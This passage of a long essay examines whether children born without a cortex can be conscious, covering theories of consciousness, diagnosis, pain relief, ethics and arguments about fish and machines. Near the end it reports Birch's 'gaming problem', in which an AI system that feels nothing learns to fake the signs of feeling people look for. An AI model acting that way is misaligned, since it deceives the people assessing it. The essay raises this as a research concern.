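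Higher-order theories need a more radical defence for a child with no cortex, because her brainstem would have to represent its own states. The model that Merker describes represents a body and its surroundings, which isn't the same as representing one's own perceptions. Damasio's map of the body comes a little closer, but a signal that the body is injured isn't a representation of being in pain. Nothing in the definition of higher-order theories requires a cortex, but of the four theories, they are probably the hardest to reconcile with the view that these children have experiences.

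Theories that locate feelings in a single area of cortex are easier to refute. Solms and Panksepp describe a patient of Damasio's who lost the insula on both sides to a viral infection. According to one theory, the insula is the basis of the feeling self, but the patient said he had a sense of self and joked about having had a brain transplant. Solms and Panksepp accept that his case disproves only that theory, since he still had the rest of his cortex.

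### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a property called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much a system as a whole influences its own states, beyond what its parts do separately. Under the theory, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. In humans, supporters expect to find this system in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, covering parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes.

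This definition does not mention a cortex, or even neurons. According to Scientific American, critics have linked the theory to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere, because it might imply that a computer chip is conscious. The theory therefore allows two possible sources of experience in these children. A surviving patch of occipital cortex lies in the hot zone and might have some experience of its own. The brainstem might also be conscious if its parts influence one another in the right way.

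Supporters originally dismissed the cerebellum, despite its huge number of neurons, because it seemed to lack the right combination of specialised parts, integration and feedback. The superior colliculus looks more promising by those standards because its layers have different jobs, it combines several senses and it exchanges signals with other structures. A supporter could reasonably accept that the colliculus has a simple form of experience.

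Nobody can check this by calculating Φ for a midbrain, because the calculation compares the whole system with many possible ways of dividing it, and the midbrain has millions of neurons. A system of *n* parts has 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 divisions into two groups alone, which is 511 for ten parts and more than 500 trillion for fifty.

A practical measure called the perturbational complexity index avoids the calculation. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the response with scalp electrodes and work out how far a computer can compress the recording. A complex response is hard to compress and gets a high score. The index separates waking from dreamless sleep and anaesthesia well, and Boly reports that several centres are testing it on unresponsive patients. But the pulse mainly stimulates the cortex, and the electrodes mainly record from it. A child without a cortex would get a very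 low score, or none, even if her brainstem supported full consciousness.

The theory also weakens the link between experience and behaviour, because an isolated patch of cortex might have experiences that never affect the parts of the brain that make the child smile. A supporter of the theory could therefore accept that a girl with hydranencephaly has experiences and still deny that her laughter expresses them.

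If someone found a child with no cortex who clearly had experiences, supporters of all four theories would have to revise their claims about human anatomy. They could keep their general definitions, because none of them strictly requires a cortex. But unless they could show that the child's brainstem broadcasts information, contains the right feedback, represents its own states or has enough Φ, their theory would survive only because nobody could test it.

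### Coppola's review and recent reactions

Coppola starts from a similar position, asking what is sufficient for any experience at all, and treats behaviour as evidence, as doctors do. He reviews evidence from brain scans, electrical stimulation, injuries, and people and animals without a cortex. One finding goes against theories that give the most highly connected parts of the cortex a special role. In an analysis of 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients, stimulating the prefrontal cortex or the midline cortex further back seldom changed what people experienced. Stimulating areas devoted to a single sense did so much more easily. Stimulation below the cortex has set off severe depression and extreme pleasure.

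These effects don't show where the feelings arise, because current applied to a deep structure may change experience by changing activity in the cortex. Coppola recognises this and turns to people without a cortex to settle the question. He concludes that behavioural evidence of experience is largely compatible with having no cortex. He thinks the brain below the cortex may support simple feelings such as pain, while the cortex adds more complex abilities such as planning and self-reflection.

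His conclusion therefore depends on the human cases, and some of the most striking details come from private correspondence. One concerns a girl with anencephaly who lived much longer than usual, fed independently and smiled spontaneously. A doctor who had written about her told him that she got upset and was comforted by her mother. The doctor's recollection is useful, but it can't show what she felt or how often she responded to her mother in particular.

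In another case, a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly and a little frontal cortex made groaning sounds and looked joyful when she heard music. The case report compared her to a minimally conscious patient but still gave a diagnosis of persistent vegetative state, stating that "in absence of cerebral hemispheres there can be no consciousness". On that principle, no response to music could have changed the diagnosis, so the diagnosis can't count as evidence for the principle.

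Coppola writes at one point that the structures below the cortex seem to be the only ones required for basic experience. The cases are compatible with that claim but don't establish it, because nearly all the responsive children may have had some working cortex. He is more cautious about theories of consciousness, and says the evidence doesn't decide between the major ones because the brainstem could also integrate and broadcast information.

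Some later writers are less cautious. *When does consciousness arise?* proposes that consciousness begins below the cortex and cites the children as support for the view that feeling arises in the brainstem. It describes the four children in Shewmon's paper as having no cortical hemispheres, but Coppola notes that all four had small remnants of cortex.

Others have become more open to the idea without accepting it. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth mentioned the brain below the cortex in one sentence of a sidebar in their 2022 review of theories of consciousness. Bayne recently told Scientific American that the debate had "opened up a little bit". Seth still leans towards the cortex but said he wouldn't be "terribly surprised" if some basic forms of consciousness turned out not to need it. Their change of tone doesn't come from new examinations of the children, since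 there appear to have been none in the past decade.

### Egnor, Novella and the soul

The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor goes further, arguing in Mind Matters' *The Boy Who Proved Most Theories of Consciousness Wrong* (2025) that children such as Joey are conscious because they have a soul. In April 2026, Popular Mechanics published an article about his views and asked the Yale neurologist Steven Novella to respond. According to the magazine's paraphrase, Novella said that nobody without a cortex is conscious and that most people with hydranencephaly die before birth or within a year. He also said that children missing some regions of cortex can adapt in ways that adults can't. The two men had been arguing about the soul for years, as Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead* records.

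Egnor replied in a conversation with his co-author, the journalist Denyse O'Leary, which she reports in *What Do People Who Are Conscious But Lack a Cortex Demonstrate?* He said that a single conscious person without a cortex would disprove virtually every materialist theory of consciousness. The only exception he knew of was Solms's theory, which relies on the brainstem. He also described a boy he calls Charlie, who showed joy, sadness, fear and affection although he had less brain tissue than most people in deep comas.

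Egnor is a neurosurgeon who cared for these boys, so his account of how they behaved is useful evidence. But he reports no blind tests, and neither case rules out some remaining working cortex. The comparison with coma is also misleading, because the location of the damage matters more than the amount of tissue. Coppola cites patients who lost consciousness after injuries that left detectable damage only in the brainstem.

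Even if Charlie had no working cortex and felt everything Egnor believes he felt, that wouldn't show that he had a soul. Egnor's exception leaves a physical explanation open. He rejects Solms's account as insufficient, but even if that account fails, another based on the brainstem could be right. Workspace theory and the other cortical theories could also be revised to drop their claims about the cortex and keep their general definitions.

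His conclusion also doesn't match the abilities he describes. Egnor tells O'Leary that abstract thought, reason and free will don't originate in the physical world. The children's behaviour suggests pleasure, fear and affection, but nobody has shown that they reason abstractly. If they can feel but not reason, that fits the view that reasoning requires the cortex at least as well as it fits Egnor's view.

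A believer in the soul could say that the soul needs a working brainstem to act through, which would explain why brainstem injuries cause coma. That may be true, but it makes the same prediction about these patients as a theory in which the brainstem produces experience, so these cases don't favor either view. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* argues more modestly, conceding that a remnant of the frontal lobe might explain the children's awareness but questioning how circuits that control heartbeat and breathing could produce experience. The same question arises for the cortex, so it gives us no special reason to look beyond the brain.

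Novella's reply also has gaps, at least as the magazine reported it. Early deaths don't show that the survivors feel nothing, and Scientific American notes that some live for decades. The claim that nobody without a cortex is conscious is the point in dispute, and the article describes no examination of a responsive child to support it.

By plasticity, he could mean that the remaining cortex reorganises itself, in which case the children may be conscious without being exceptions to his rule. He could also mean that the brainstem takes over, which would make them exceptions. The magazine mentions children who lack "certain regions" of cortex, which suggests that he meant the first. That could reasonably explain consciousness in children with a healthy remnant of cortex, but someone would have to show that the remnant works. Egnor rightly complains that people often use "neuroplasticity" without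 saying what has changed, but this is not a reason to doubt that such changes occur, as he takes it to be.

The exchange was also confused about the condition. The article said only a few cases of hydranencephaly had been documented, although one medical review covered 76 patients. It also suggested that Egnor and O'Leary's book implies that thousands of people are walking around without a cortex. Egnor denied this and said that nobody can walk without one, which is broadly consistent with what doctors report about these children. He does say there are "thousands of people without brain hemispheres" who are conscious, but he gives no count. A single clear case would refute Novella, but nobody has documented one yet.

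## How should these children be diagnosed and cared for?

Whichever theory of consciousness is right, doctors have to decide how to classify these children, whether to give them pain relief and how hard to try to keep them alive. Many doctors start by assuming that a child with hydranencephaly is in a vegetative state.

### The 1994 classification

The classification owes much to a joint task force of five American medical societies, including the American Academy of Neurology and the American Academy of Pediatrics (Borthwick, *The permanent vegetative state*). *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state* (Multi-Society Task Force on PVS, 1994) lists three kinds of disorder that can cause the persistent vegetative state. These are sudden brain injuries, degenerative or metabolic diseases, and severe congenital malformations of the nervous system, which include hydranencephaly.

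Merker thinks the task force did so because it equated consciousness with the cortex. Yet it defined the vegetative state by behaviour. The patient must show no sustained, reproducible, purposeful or voluntary response to sights, sounds, touch or pain. On that definition, a missing cortex could explain why a child is in a vegetative state, but it can't establish that she is in one. A girl who reliably smiles at her mother's voice doesn't fit the definition unless her doctor considers the smile a reflex.

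In his lecture slides for doctors, *Persistent Vegetative State & Minimally Conscious State*, Plioplys (2006) says that doctors can diagnose a persistent vegetative state at birth only in anencephaly and must wait three to six months with other severe malformations. The delay is sensible, because even healthy newborns do little that is clearly purposeful. He adds that he received many patients with this diagnosis during 5,133 patient-years of caring for severely disabled people, mostly children and young adults, and found that none of them fitted it. The slides don't describe his examinations, so this is weak evidence about how often doctors misdiagnose the condition.

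The minimally conscious state, which specialists defined in 2002, fits a responsive child better. A patient needs to show only one of four kinds of behaviour, one of which includes smiling or crying in response to relevant events. But the behaviour must not be a reflex, so a doctor who believes that experience needs a cortex can still dismiss a smile as a reflex.

The criteria for leaving this category are much less suitable. On two occasions, a patient must either answer six simple yes/no questions correctly or use two objects properly. A child with stiff limbs and no speech would fail, however much she felt. When researchers tried a children's version on healthy toddlers, none under two passed the communication test, according to *Disorders of Consciousness in Children* (Slomine and Suskauer, 2024).

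### Later guidance and a better examination

The main American guideline is now Giacino, Katz and colleagues' (2018) *Practice guideline update recommendations summary*, which puts the rate of misdiagnosis in disorders of consciousness at around 40%. It also drops the term "permanent vegetative state", partly because the task force had little evidence about late recovery. Only 27 of the task force's patients had been followed for more than a year, and some of the follow-up came from personal communications. Late recovery is hardly relevant to a child born without a cortex, but this is a reason not to treat the 1994 report as definitive.

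In *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018), Giacino and colleagues found no evidence on how to diagnose children with prolonged disorders of consciousness, so they extended their advice for adults to children. They advise doctors to treat anything that could hide awareness, make sure the patient is alert, use a standard scale and repeat the examination. According to its guideline page, the American Academy of Neurology reaffirmed these recommendations in July 2024.

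Even with newer paediatric guidance, clinicians treating a child with hydranencephaly have to rely on advice written for other patients. Slomine and Suskauer note that only 3 of the 18 American recommendations concern children, and their review concentrates on brain injuries acquired after birth. The European Academy of Neurology's *Pediatric disorders of consciousness* also describes these disorders as the result of acquired injury.

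Under a European rule for adults, doctors should diagnose the highest level of consciousness that a patient's behaviour, EEG or brain imaging indicates. The same rule would suit a child with hydranencephaly well, because a flat EEG couldn't then override a response that doctors had seen.

Repeated examinations also help. Slomine and Suskauer describe a Warsaw clinic that tests children five times in two weeks and uses the best result. If a child has a 30% chance of responding on any one day, a single examination will miss her response 70% of the time, but all five will miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Using the best result also increases false alarms. If a meaningless smile has a 5% chance of being mistaken for a response in each examination, the chance of at least one such mistake in five is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A doctor should therefore look for a response that recurs under the same conditions.

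A fair examination would also include hearing and sight tests, and the doctor should ask the parents beforehand which voices, songs and games the child responds to best. The written diagnosis could describe the brain and the behaviour separately, for example "hydranencephaly; turns to voices; smiles at her mother on four of five visits".

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The full title of *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* calls the developmental vegetative state a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Suppose a doctor tells nursing home staff that a girl is unaware of them. They talk to her less and rarely play with her, and nobody arranges therapy or asks whether a different drug would control her seizures with less drowsiness. She has few chances to learn to recognize a voice or enjoy a game. When the doctor returns, she is passive, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. She may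 have become less responsive, or she may still respond as before when nobody is looking.

In other patients, doctors' decisions affect outcomes. Giacino and colleagues cite a study of adults with severe head injuries in which 70% of hospital deaths were associated with the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. Withdrawal depended more on which hospital the patient was in than on age, sex or the initial signs of brain damage. In another study, patients who went home or to a rehabilitation hospital were less likely to die within three years than those who went to nursing facilities, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

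Those adjustments may have missed some differences in how ill the patients were. A comparison of children with hydranencephaly at home and in institutions would have the same problem, because parents may be less able to keep a sicker child at home. The children in institutions might then be passive because their brain damage is worse.

Survival is a poor measure of whether a vegetative diagnosis leads to worse care. In *Life expectancy of children in vegetative and minimally conscious states*, Strauss, Ashwal and colleagues (2000) found little difference in survival between children in a vegetative state and minimally conscious children who couldn't move about. Minimally conscious children who could move about lived much longer. If a vegetative diagnosis greatly reduced the quality of care, one might expect children in a vegetative state to die sooner than minimally conscious children who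 couldn't move about, but both groups may have received similar care.

A randomised trial would be better. Researchers couldn't ethically deprive children of attention, but they could give them more. Half the children in a group of institutions would immediately start a daily programme of familiar voices, music, touch and play, and the other half would start three months later. People who didn't know which group a child was in would score videos of the child's responses. Random assignment would make the groups about equally ill on average, so if the first group became more responsive than the second, the extra attention would be the likely reason. A negative result would be less informative, because three months of the programme may not undo the effects of years of neglect.

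Little is known about whether such programmes help people with brain injuries. Plioplys cites a review that found only three usable reports, which covered 68 patients and used methods too different to compare. But talking to a child and playing her music cost very little and are unlikely to harm her if staff stop when she seems distressed, so staff need not wait for a trial.

### Do these children need pain relief?

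Merker says that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief or an anaesthetic for a child who is crying during an invasive procedure. He gives no figures, so it's unclear how common this is now. He compares the situation to that of newborn babies, whom surgeons once routinely operated on without adequate anaesthesia.

The paediatrician K. J. S. Anand, who had studied pain in newborns, takes up the comparison in his commentary on Merker's article. He cites studies in which patients with cognitive impairments, who are more often in pain, received less pain relief than similar patients without impairments. Elderly people with dementia also received fewer and smaller doses. In the nineteenth century, some leading American doctors thought that the ability to feel pain depended on intelligence and memory.

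Anand argues against researchers, including Stuart Derbyshire, who doubt that a fetus or very premature baby feels pain. In their view, an injury can trigger movements and stress responses by reflex, but pain requires signals to travel through the thalamus to a sufficiently mature cortex. Some also think that pain requires more mental development than a newborn has.

The dispute is partly about the definition of pain. The standard definition that Anand quotes came with a note that people learn to use the word through early experiences of injury. He thinks this has led doctors into circular reasoning, in which babies must learn what pain is before they can feel it but can learn this only by feeling it. He is right that feeling pain can't depend on learning the word, but that doesn't refute a critic who thinks the brain must reach a certain stage of development before it can feel pain.

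Anand's main biological argument is that a developing brain may process pain with different structures from an adult's, so a baby's lack of mature adult pathways doesn't show that it feels no pain. Like Devor, he notes that the thalamus matters more for adult pain than the cortical area for touch does, and he adds that the thalamus matures earlier than the cortex.

These are good reasons not to assume that pain needs a mature cortex, but weaker reasons to think it needs no cortex at all. Adults who lose one area of the cortex still have the others, and Anand cites cortical responses to painful stimuli in premature babies as support for his view. He also says that the experience of pain must come before any response to it, but people pull a hand away from a hot stove by reflex before they feel the burn. So a child's crying is evidence of pain but doesn't prove it.

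The evidence about pain in patients who seem unaware is conflicting, so Giacino and colleagues advise doctors to avoid definite conclusions and to always assess and treat pain.

### What the anaesthetists did

The boy Tovar and Thoeny described had anaesthetics for three procedures at their hospital. For an MRI scan at five months, he breathed the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane, presumably mainly to keep him still. When the doctors removed the breathing device, his vocal cords closed in a spasm, but he recovered quickly once they pushed air into his lungs.

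At 22 months he had an operation to insert a feeding tube. The anaesthetists gave him propofol and sevoflurane, along with 1.2 mg of morphine for pain. They left out the usual muscle relaxant because his muscles were already very slack. When he grimaced and cried at the end, they took out the breathing tube. He was already taking morphine at home in doses twice as large and had become dependent on it. He then spent 24 days in hospital being treated for opioid withdrawal.

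Ten months later, surgeons removed his tonsils and adenoids because he was struggling to breathe. This time the anaesthetists used sevoflurane, the opioid fentanyl and one other drug, and tried to keep him breathing on his own until his airway was secure. His vocal cords went into spasm again, and his oxygen level and heart rate fell until emergency drugs took effect.

Tovar and Thoeny don't discuss whether the boy could feel pain. They treated him much as they would another child with a difficult airway. They recommend short-acting opioids and sedatives because such children may stop breathing afterwards. The case shows that full anaesthesia is possible in hydranencephaly but can be dangerous.

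Doctors have to weigh those dangers against the harm of untreated pain. Let *p* be the chance that a child can feel pain, *U* the harm of leaving it untreated if she can, and *C* the expected harm from the drug. Giving the drug is better if *pU* is greater than *C*. If an operation without pain relief would be 50 times as bad for a child who can feel pain as the drug's expected side effects, doctors should give pain relief even if they think there is only a 3% chance that she can feel it.

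Numbing cream before a blood test carries so little risk that there is hardly any reason to refuse it. Long-term morphine needs more thought because it can cause constipation, dependence and breathing problems. A doctor should look for a treatable cause of a child's crying, such as reflux or a blocked shunt, and check whether she settles after a dose of morphine. If she doesn't, the drug may be harming her without helping.

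### Rights and moral standing

Some philosophers think we owe these children more than comfort. In *Congenitally decorticate children's potential and rights*, Andersson (2020) starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's view that rights belong to agents, beings who act for their own purposes. She argues that these children have a rudimentary capacity for agency and the potential for more, and that this gives them "preparatory rights" to a stimulating intellectual and social environment.

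If she is right, a nursing home that keeps a child clean and free from pain but never plays with her wrongs that child. The evidence is the weak point of this argument. In her summary of the paper, Andersson mentions critics who consider the behaviour "merely sophisticated reflexes", and a reflex isn't agency. Pressing a switch to start a favourite toy is better evidence of agency than smiling, but few of these children seem able to do it. Nobody knows how much more agency a child without a cortex could develop, and withholding stimulation would make it harder to find out.

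Other writers set stricter conditions for full moral standing. *At the Edge of Viability*, on the treatment of very premature babies, presumes that a baby born after about 26 weeks is a person unless there are compelling reasons to think it lacks a well-developed cortex. Hydranencephaly would be such a reason. According to *The Unethical Texas Heartbeat Law*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that humans acquire moral status only when a higher form of consciousness begins after birth.

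Critics often object that this would also exclude healthy newborns. Supporters can reply that a healthy newborn will normally develop the relevant capacity, but then they are relying on potential, as Andersson does.

*Debate*, a discussion of resuscitating premature babies, links the wrongness of killing to self-consciousness and desires for the future, but it also holds that every being that can feel has an interest in not suffering. On this view, a child who could feel pain but had no concept of her future would still have a claim to an anaesthetic.

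### Must doctors prolong the child's life?

A child's ability to suffer doesn't by itself settle whether doctors should keep her alive. It can be a reason against intensive care, because she may feel the tubes and repeated suctioning of her airway. If she enjoys music and company, that is a reason to help her live longer. If she feels nothing, treatment can't hurt her, but it is hard to see how it benefits her either.

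Wilkinson (2016), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Postnatal Treatment of Severe Congenital Hydrocephalus*, imagines a baby, Carl, who has hydranencephaly and whose parents want a shunt. He argues that calling the operation futile, as some doctors would, hides a value judgement about which benefits count. He thinks it should be refused only if it would harm Carl or other people, for example by using up scarce resources.

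A shunt operation is fairly minor and not usually very painful, so harm to Carl is a weak reason to refuse. Wilkinson adds that the absence of a cortex "might be thought to be incompatible with pain perception", which would make this reason even weaker. That claim is disputed, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because doctors can give Carl pain relief.

Wilkinson estimates that shunt treatment costs about $9,400 per year of life saved. If, for illustration, a year of Carl's life counts as a tenth of a year in full health, the cost is $94,000 per healthy year, which some health systems might accept. If Carl feels nothing, one might count the benefit to him as zero, and treatment would then not be worth any price for his sake. Keeping a baby on a ventilator could cost more than $1 million a year, so Wilkinson thinks concerns about cost should focus on intensive care.

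Refusing surgery also carries a risk that Wilkinson calls "palliative harm". Doctors may withhold a shunt because they expect a baby to die soon, but the baby may live for years with a huge head and worse disabilities. In the 1950s, doctors in Chicago left 45 infants with severe hydrocephalus untreated because the outlook seemed so poor, and 24 survived. A shunt can therefore be part of comfort care, even when doctors and parents have agreed not to use a ventilator.

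In *The Relational Potential Standard*, Wightman, Kett and colleagues (2019) propose that the basis for giving life-sustaining treatment to children with profound cognitive disabilities should instead be the child's potential for relationships. Under this standard, evidence that a child knows her family would matter more than her score on a coma scale.

### Organ donation and the definition of death

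In the United States, doctors can declare a patient dead when the whole brain, including the brainstem, has irreversibly stopped working. British doctors look for the irreversible loss of brainstem function. A child with hydranencephaly who breathes on her own is alive by both standards, so surgeons can't remove her heart for a transplant.

Some philosophers and doctors would define death as the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness. Others would keep the present definition but let surgeons take vital organs from living babies with anencephaly, whose organs often deteriorate before the brainstem fails. Both proposals could save other children's lives. If their supporters rely on the claim that nobody can be conscious without a cortex, the proposals would seem to apply to children with hydranencephaly too.

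Merker lists the definition of death among the questions his evidence affects, but he leaves it to others. His evidence doesn't prove that these children are conscious, but it makes the missing cortex a poor basis for declaring a child dead, because a mistake would kill someone who could feel. The diagnosis of hydranencephaly may also be wrong, as it was for the boy Lorber reported in 1965.

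## Can a missing part show that an animal or a machine is not conscious?

A doctor who concludes from a scan that a child feels nothing is using a form of argument that people also apply to fish and machines:

1. Experience requires X.
2. This being lacks X.
3. Therefore this being has no experience.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, even if the being smiles or cries. But the conclusion is only as certain as the premises. Someone who is 70% sure that pain requires a cortex, and certain that fish lack one, can still be up to 30% confident that fish feel pain.

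### Three meanings of X

X may be a named organ, a pattern of connections that more than one part of the brain could have, or a function that many different things could perform. The table shows how one clear case of a child who has experiences but no working cortex would affect each version of premise 1.

| What X is | Example | Effect of the case |
|---|---|---|
| A named organ | The cerebral cortex | Premise 1 is false for humans |
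| An arrangement of connections | Layered maps joined by feedback loops | Premise 1 could still be true if her brainstem has the arrangement |
| A function | Making information available to many systems at once | Premise 1 could still be true if her brainstem performs the function |

If a child with hydranencephaly were conscious, that would not refute the claim that fish need a cortex to be conscious. But it would remove much of the reason for believing the claim, because the evidence that experience depends on the cortex comes mainly from people.

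The claim that consciousness requires a certain arrangement or function is harder to refute than the claim that it requires a particular organ, but it is also harder to use as evidence that a given child, animal or machine is not conscious. A pathologist can check whether a cortex is missing, but finding out whether a brainstem makes information widely available would take years of experiments that nobody has done. Anyone who argues that consciousness requires such a function, rather than a cortex, therefore can't use a scan to settle whether a child is conscious.

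Merker also argues from a missing part when he says that a jellyfish is not conscious because its nerve net lacks the "specific structural arrangements" that consciousness needs. He and his critics therefore agree that a missing part can rule out experience, but disagree about which part.

### Parts that only some brains need

"Necessary" is also ambiguous. Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, points out that a brain region can be necessary for pain at a particular time, so that switching it off would stop the pain, without being necessary at every time. The brain might adapt and later produce pain without it. He thinks several areas of the human cortex are necessary in the first sense, but none in the second.

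His main example is the insula. Some patients with damage to one insula no longer responded normally to pain, yet others with much more damage, on both sides, still reported pain. In a 2009 study, Starr and colleagues scanned patients with one damaged insula while applying painful stimuli. The patients could describe the sensation and its unpleasantness, although the scans detected no activity in either insula. Two other areas of the cortex were more active than usual and may have taken over the insula's role.

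Those two areas are also cortical, so the study doesn't show that anything below the cortex could take over. But it shows why injuries are an unreliable guide to what a brain needs. Even if every adult who lost the cortex also lost all experience, a child whose brainstem never came to depend on a cortex might still feel pleasure.

A similar difference can arise between species. In fish, the counterpart of the superior colliculus organises pursuit and flight. Shiller suggests in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* that human ancestors also relied on this structure for most visual processing, until the cortex gradually took over. Fish can use their eyes to catch prey without a visual cortex, but someone who studied only people with damaged visual cortex might conclude that no animal could. This ability does not settle whether fish have visual experiences.

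### Key's argument about fish

The best-developed argument from a missing part concerns pain in fish. Fish often behave as if they feel pain. According to Michel's *Fish and Microchips*, fish injected with a harmful chemical will leave an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare one contains a painkiller, and fish can spend months avoiding a place where they were hooked. Michel grants that such behaviour is a good reason to attribute pain unless there is a "defeater", a good reason not to draw that conclusion. Sharks, for example, show some of the same behaviour but lack nociceptors, the nerve fibres that respond to harmful stimuli.

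The neuroscientist Brian Key thinks there is a defeater for other fish as well. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014), he notes that fish still flee from nets and electric shocks after experimenters remove the forebrain. Many still learn to avoid shocks, though more slowly. Fish that have lost a tail fin keep swimming against a current, whereas Key would expect an animal in pain to protect the injury.

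Key also cites an experiment in which rats were injected in the paw with an irritant. The rats shake and lick the paw even when a cut has separated the forebrain from the brainstem. Morphine reduces this behaviour only if the connection is intact. Key infers that rats feel pain in the forebrain. But morphine might act on the forebrain, which then inhibits the brainstem, so the result doesn't show where the pain is felt.

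Key then lists what he thinks a vertebrate brain needs for pain: separate sensory areas, maps of the body or surroundings, layers, columns of cells that work together, and strong connections within and between areas. He also accepts "functionally analogous counterparts", so he requires this arrangement but not necessarily a cortex. Birds may qualify, because parts of their forebrain seem to work like the layers of a mammal's cortex. He thinks fish don't qualify, because sensory signals spread diffusely through the corresponding part of their forebrain. Some fish have layers and columns lower in the brain, but he says these regions lack the necessary feedback loops.

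Critics often took this to mean that only animals with a human cortex can feel pain. In *Going beyond just-so stories*, Key (2016) replies that he never said so, and that the features on his list are necessary for pain but may not be sufficient.

If a child with no working cortex felt pain, Key would have to say either that her midbrain contains the required loops or that his list of requirements is wrong. Either answer would weaken his case that fish don't feel pain. If a human midbrain had the loops, a fish's might too, and if the list is wrong, fish could lack what is on it and still feel pain. The child's pain still wouldn't prove that fish feel pain, because it might depend on her thalamus or basal ganglia, which might differ from a fish's in some important way.

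### Replies to Key

Key (2016) restated the argument in *Why fish do not feel pain*, a paper in the journal *Animal Sentience*. The journal published more than 40 responses. In a later reply, Key acknowledged that most commentators seemed to disagree with him, but said that popularity doesn't settle scientific questions.

Shriver replies that mammals with damage to certain cortical areas still react to a harmful stimulus but stop avoiding the place where they received it. This resembles people on morphine who say they still feel a pain but no longer mind it. Avoiding the place therefore seems a better sign of unpleasant pain than pulling back a paw. Fish, birds and reptiles can all learn to avoid such places, so Shriver thinks other parts of their brains probably do the same job as the mammalian cortex.

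However, an animal might learn to avoid a place without feeling anything. Kolb and Whishaw's rats learned to avoid a source of shocks with no cortex. This supports Shriver's view that other structures can serve the same function, but it doesn't show that the function involves feeling. Shiller observes that Merker cites the rat experiments to argue that consciousness is widespread, while Key cites them to argue that it is rare.

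Damasio and Damasio (2016), in *Pain and other feelings in animals*, dispute the premise that human pain depends entirely on the cortex. They argue that the distinguishing feature of a feeling is its valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Key emphasises the cortex's ability to amplify signals and spread them widely, but the Damasios don't see how that would make a signal unpleasant. They think valence probably originates below the cortex, in structures that regulate the body. They also say that Key relies on the few patients who lost pain after damage to the thalamus, although in most such patients pain persists or gets worse. They argue that nobody can use the premise to rule out pain in fish, but they don't claim that fish feel pain. Merker (2016), in *Drawing the line on pain*, also rejects the premise.

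Derbyshire (2016), who sides with Key, concedes in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* that circuits below the cortex might support an immediate, raw "pain" in fish. He thinks the cortex is necessary for pain that the subject explicitly knows about. But if raw pain feels like anything, it is the kind of experience in question in children with hydranencephaly.

Other critics accept that humans need a cortex to feel pain but doubt that fish need one. Seth (2016), in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out*, argues that consciousness in other animals may depend on different mechanisms. Philosophers call this "multiple realisation". Just as two corkscrews can remove corks by different mechanisms, perhaps two kinds of brain can produce pain in different ways.

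Michel objects that this reply rules out too little. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger showed that headless frogs could behave with apparent purpose. A headless frog with acid on its thigh tried to wipe it off with the foot on that side, and if that foot had been amputated, the frog eventually used the other one. Physiologists argued for half a century about whether such frogs felt pain. Anyone who says that pain may arise in some unknown way can't rule out pain in the frog's spinal cord, or even in a paramecium, a single cell that backs away from acid. Michel concludes that the appeal to multiple realisation can't settle the dispute about fish.

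Key instead asks his critics to identify the brainstem circuit that performs the cortex's function. That is a reasonable request, and Merker had already made a detailed proposal in 2007. But Key's own list has a similar gap, because he doesn't explain why columns and feedback loops should produce any feeling. A possible compromise is that pain can occur in different kinds of tissue but always requires certain processing steps. Supporters of this view would have to say what those steps are before using them to rule out pain in fish.

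Michel considers hydranencephaly as a more direct reply to Key, but sets it aside because the responsive children may have some working cortex and may be responding unconsciously. He adds that the missing cortex might be a reason to discount the children's responses as evidence of consciousness, though using it that way assumes that consciousness requires a cortex, which is the point in dispute.

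The July 2025 forum post *fish feel pain* argues that painful stimuli distract fish from other threats, which a reflex wouldn't normally do. This is better evidence of conscious pain than a twitch, but an unconscious signal could also compete for a fish's limited attention.

### Arguments about machines

Some sceptics answer Merker that language models and agents trained by trial and error also behave in ways people associate with consciousness. They ask why the children's behaviour should show feeling if the machines' behaviour doesn't. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on behaviour alone, but the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another, depending on what else could explain it.

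Key similarly cites computer models of the brain that perform tasks involving memory and reasoning. He writes that if we assume these models aren't conscious, complex behaviour needn't involve awareness. The conclusion follows from that assumption, so anyone who doubts the assumption would need a different argument.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) begins with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 had an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months she slept and woke but didn't respond. Staff presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube. Once she could communicate through a keyboard, she reported that suction through her mouth had frightened her and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Her case shows that an unresponsive patient can suffer, but it doesn't show that a person without a cortex can.

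Birch concludes that nobody should presume a being feels nothing when there is a realistic possibility that it feels. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes that possibility too serious to ignore and is detailed enough to guide precautions. He counts all adult vertebrates, including fish, as sentience candidates.

He also proposes a rule for neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. An organoid becomes a candidate if it has a working brainstem, including a midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial equivalent would also be enough. Under this rule, having a brainstem is a reason for caution, whereas Key dismisses the possibility of pain because a part is missing. By the same standard, most children with hydranencephaly who survive infancy would be candidates, however much of their cortex remains.

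Birch distinguishes the ability to feel from intelligence in AI, and repeats the distinction in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. A computer emulation of an animal's brain might feel something without being intelligent. An intelligent system that feels nothing might learn to produce whatever signs of feeling people look for, which Birch calls the gaming problem. He suggests looking beneath the behaviour for functions that are important in theories of consciousness, such as a global workspace, especially if the system developed them without anyone building them in.

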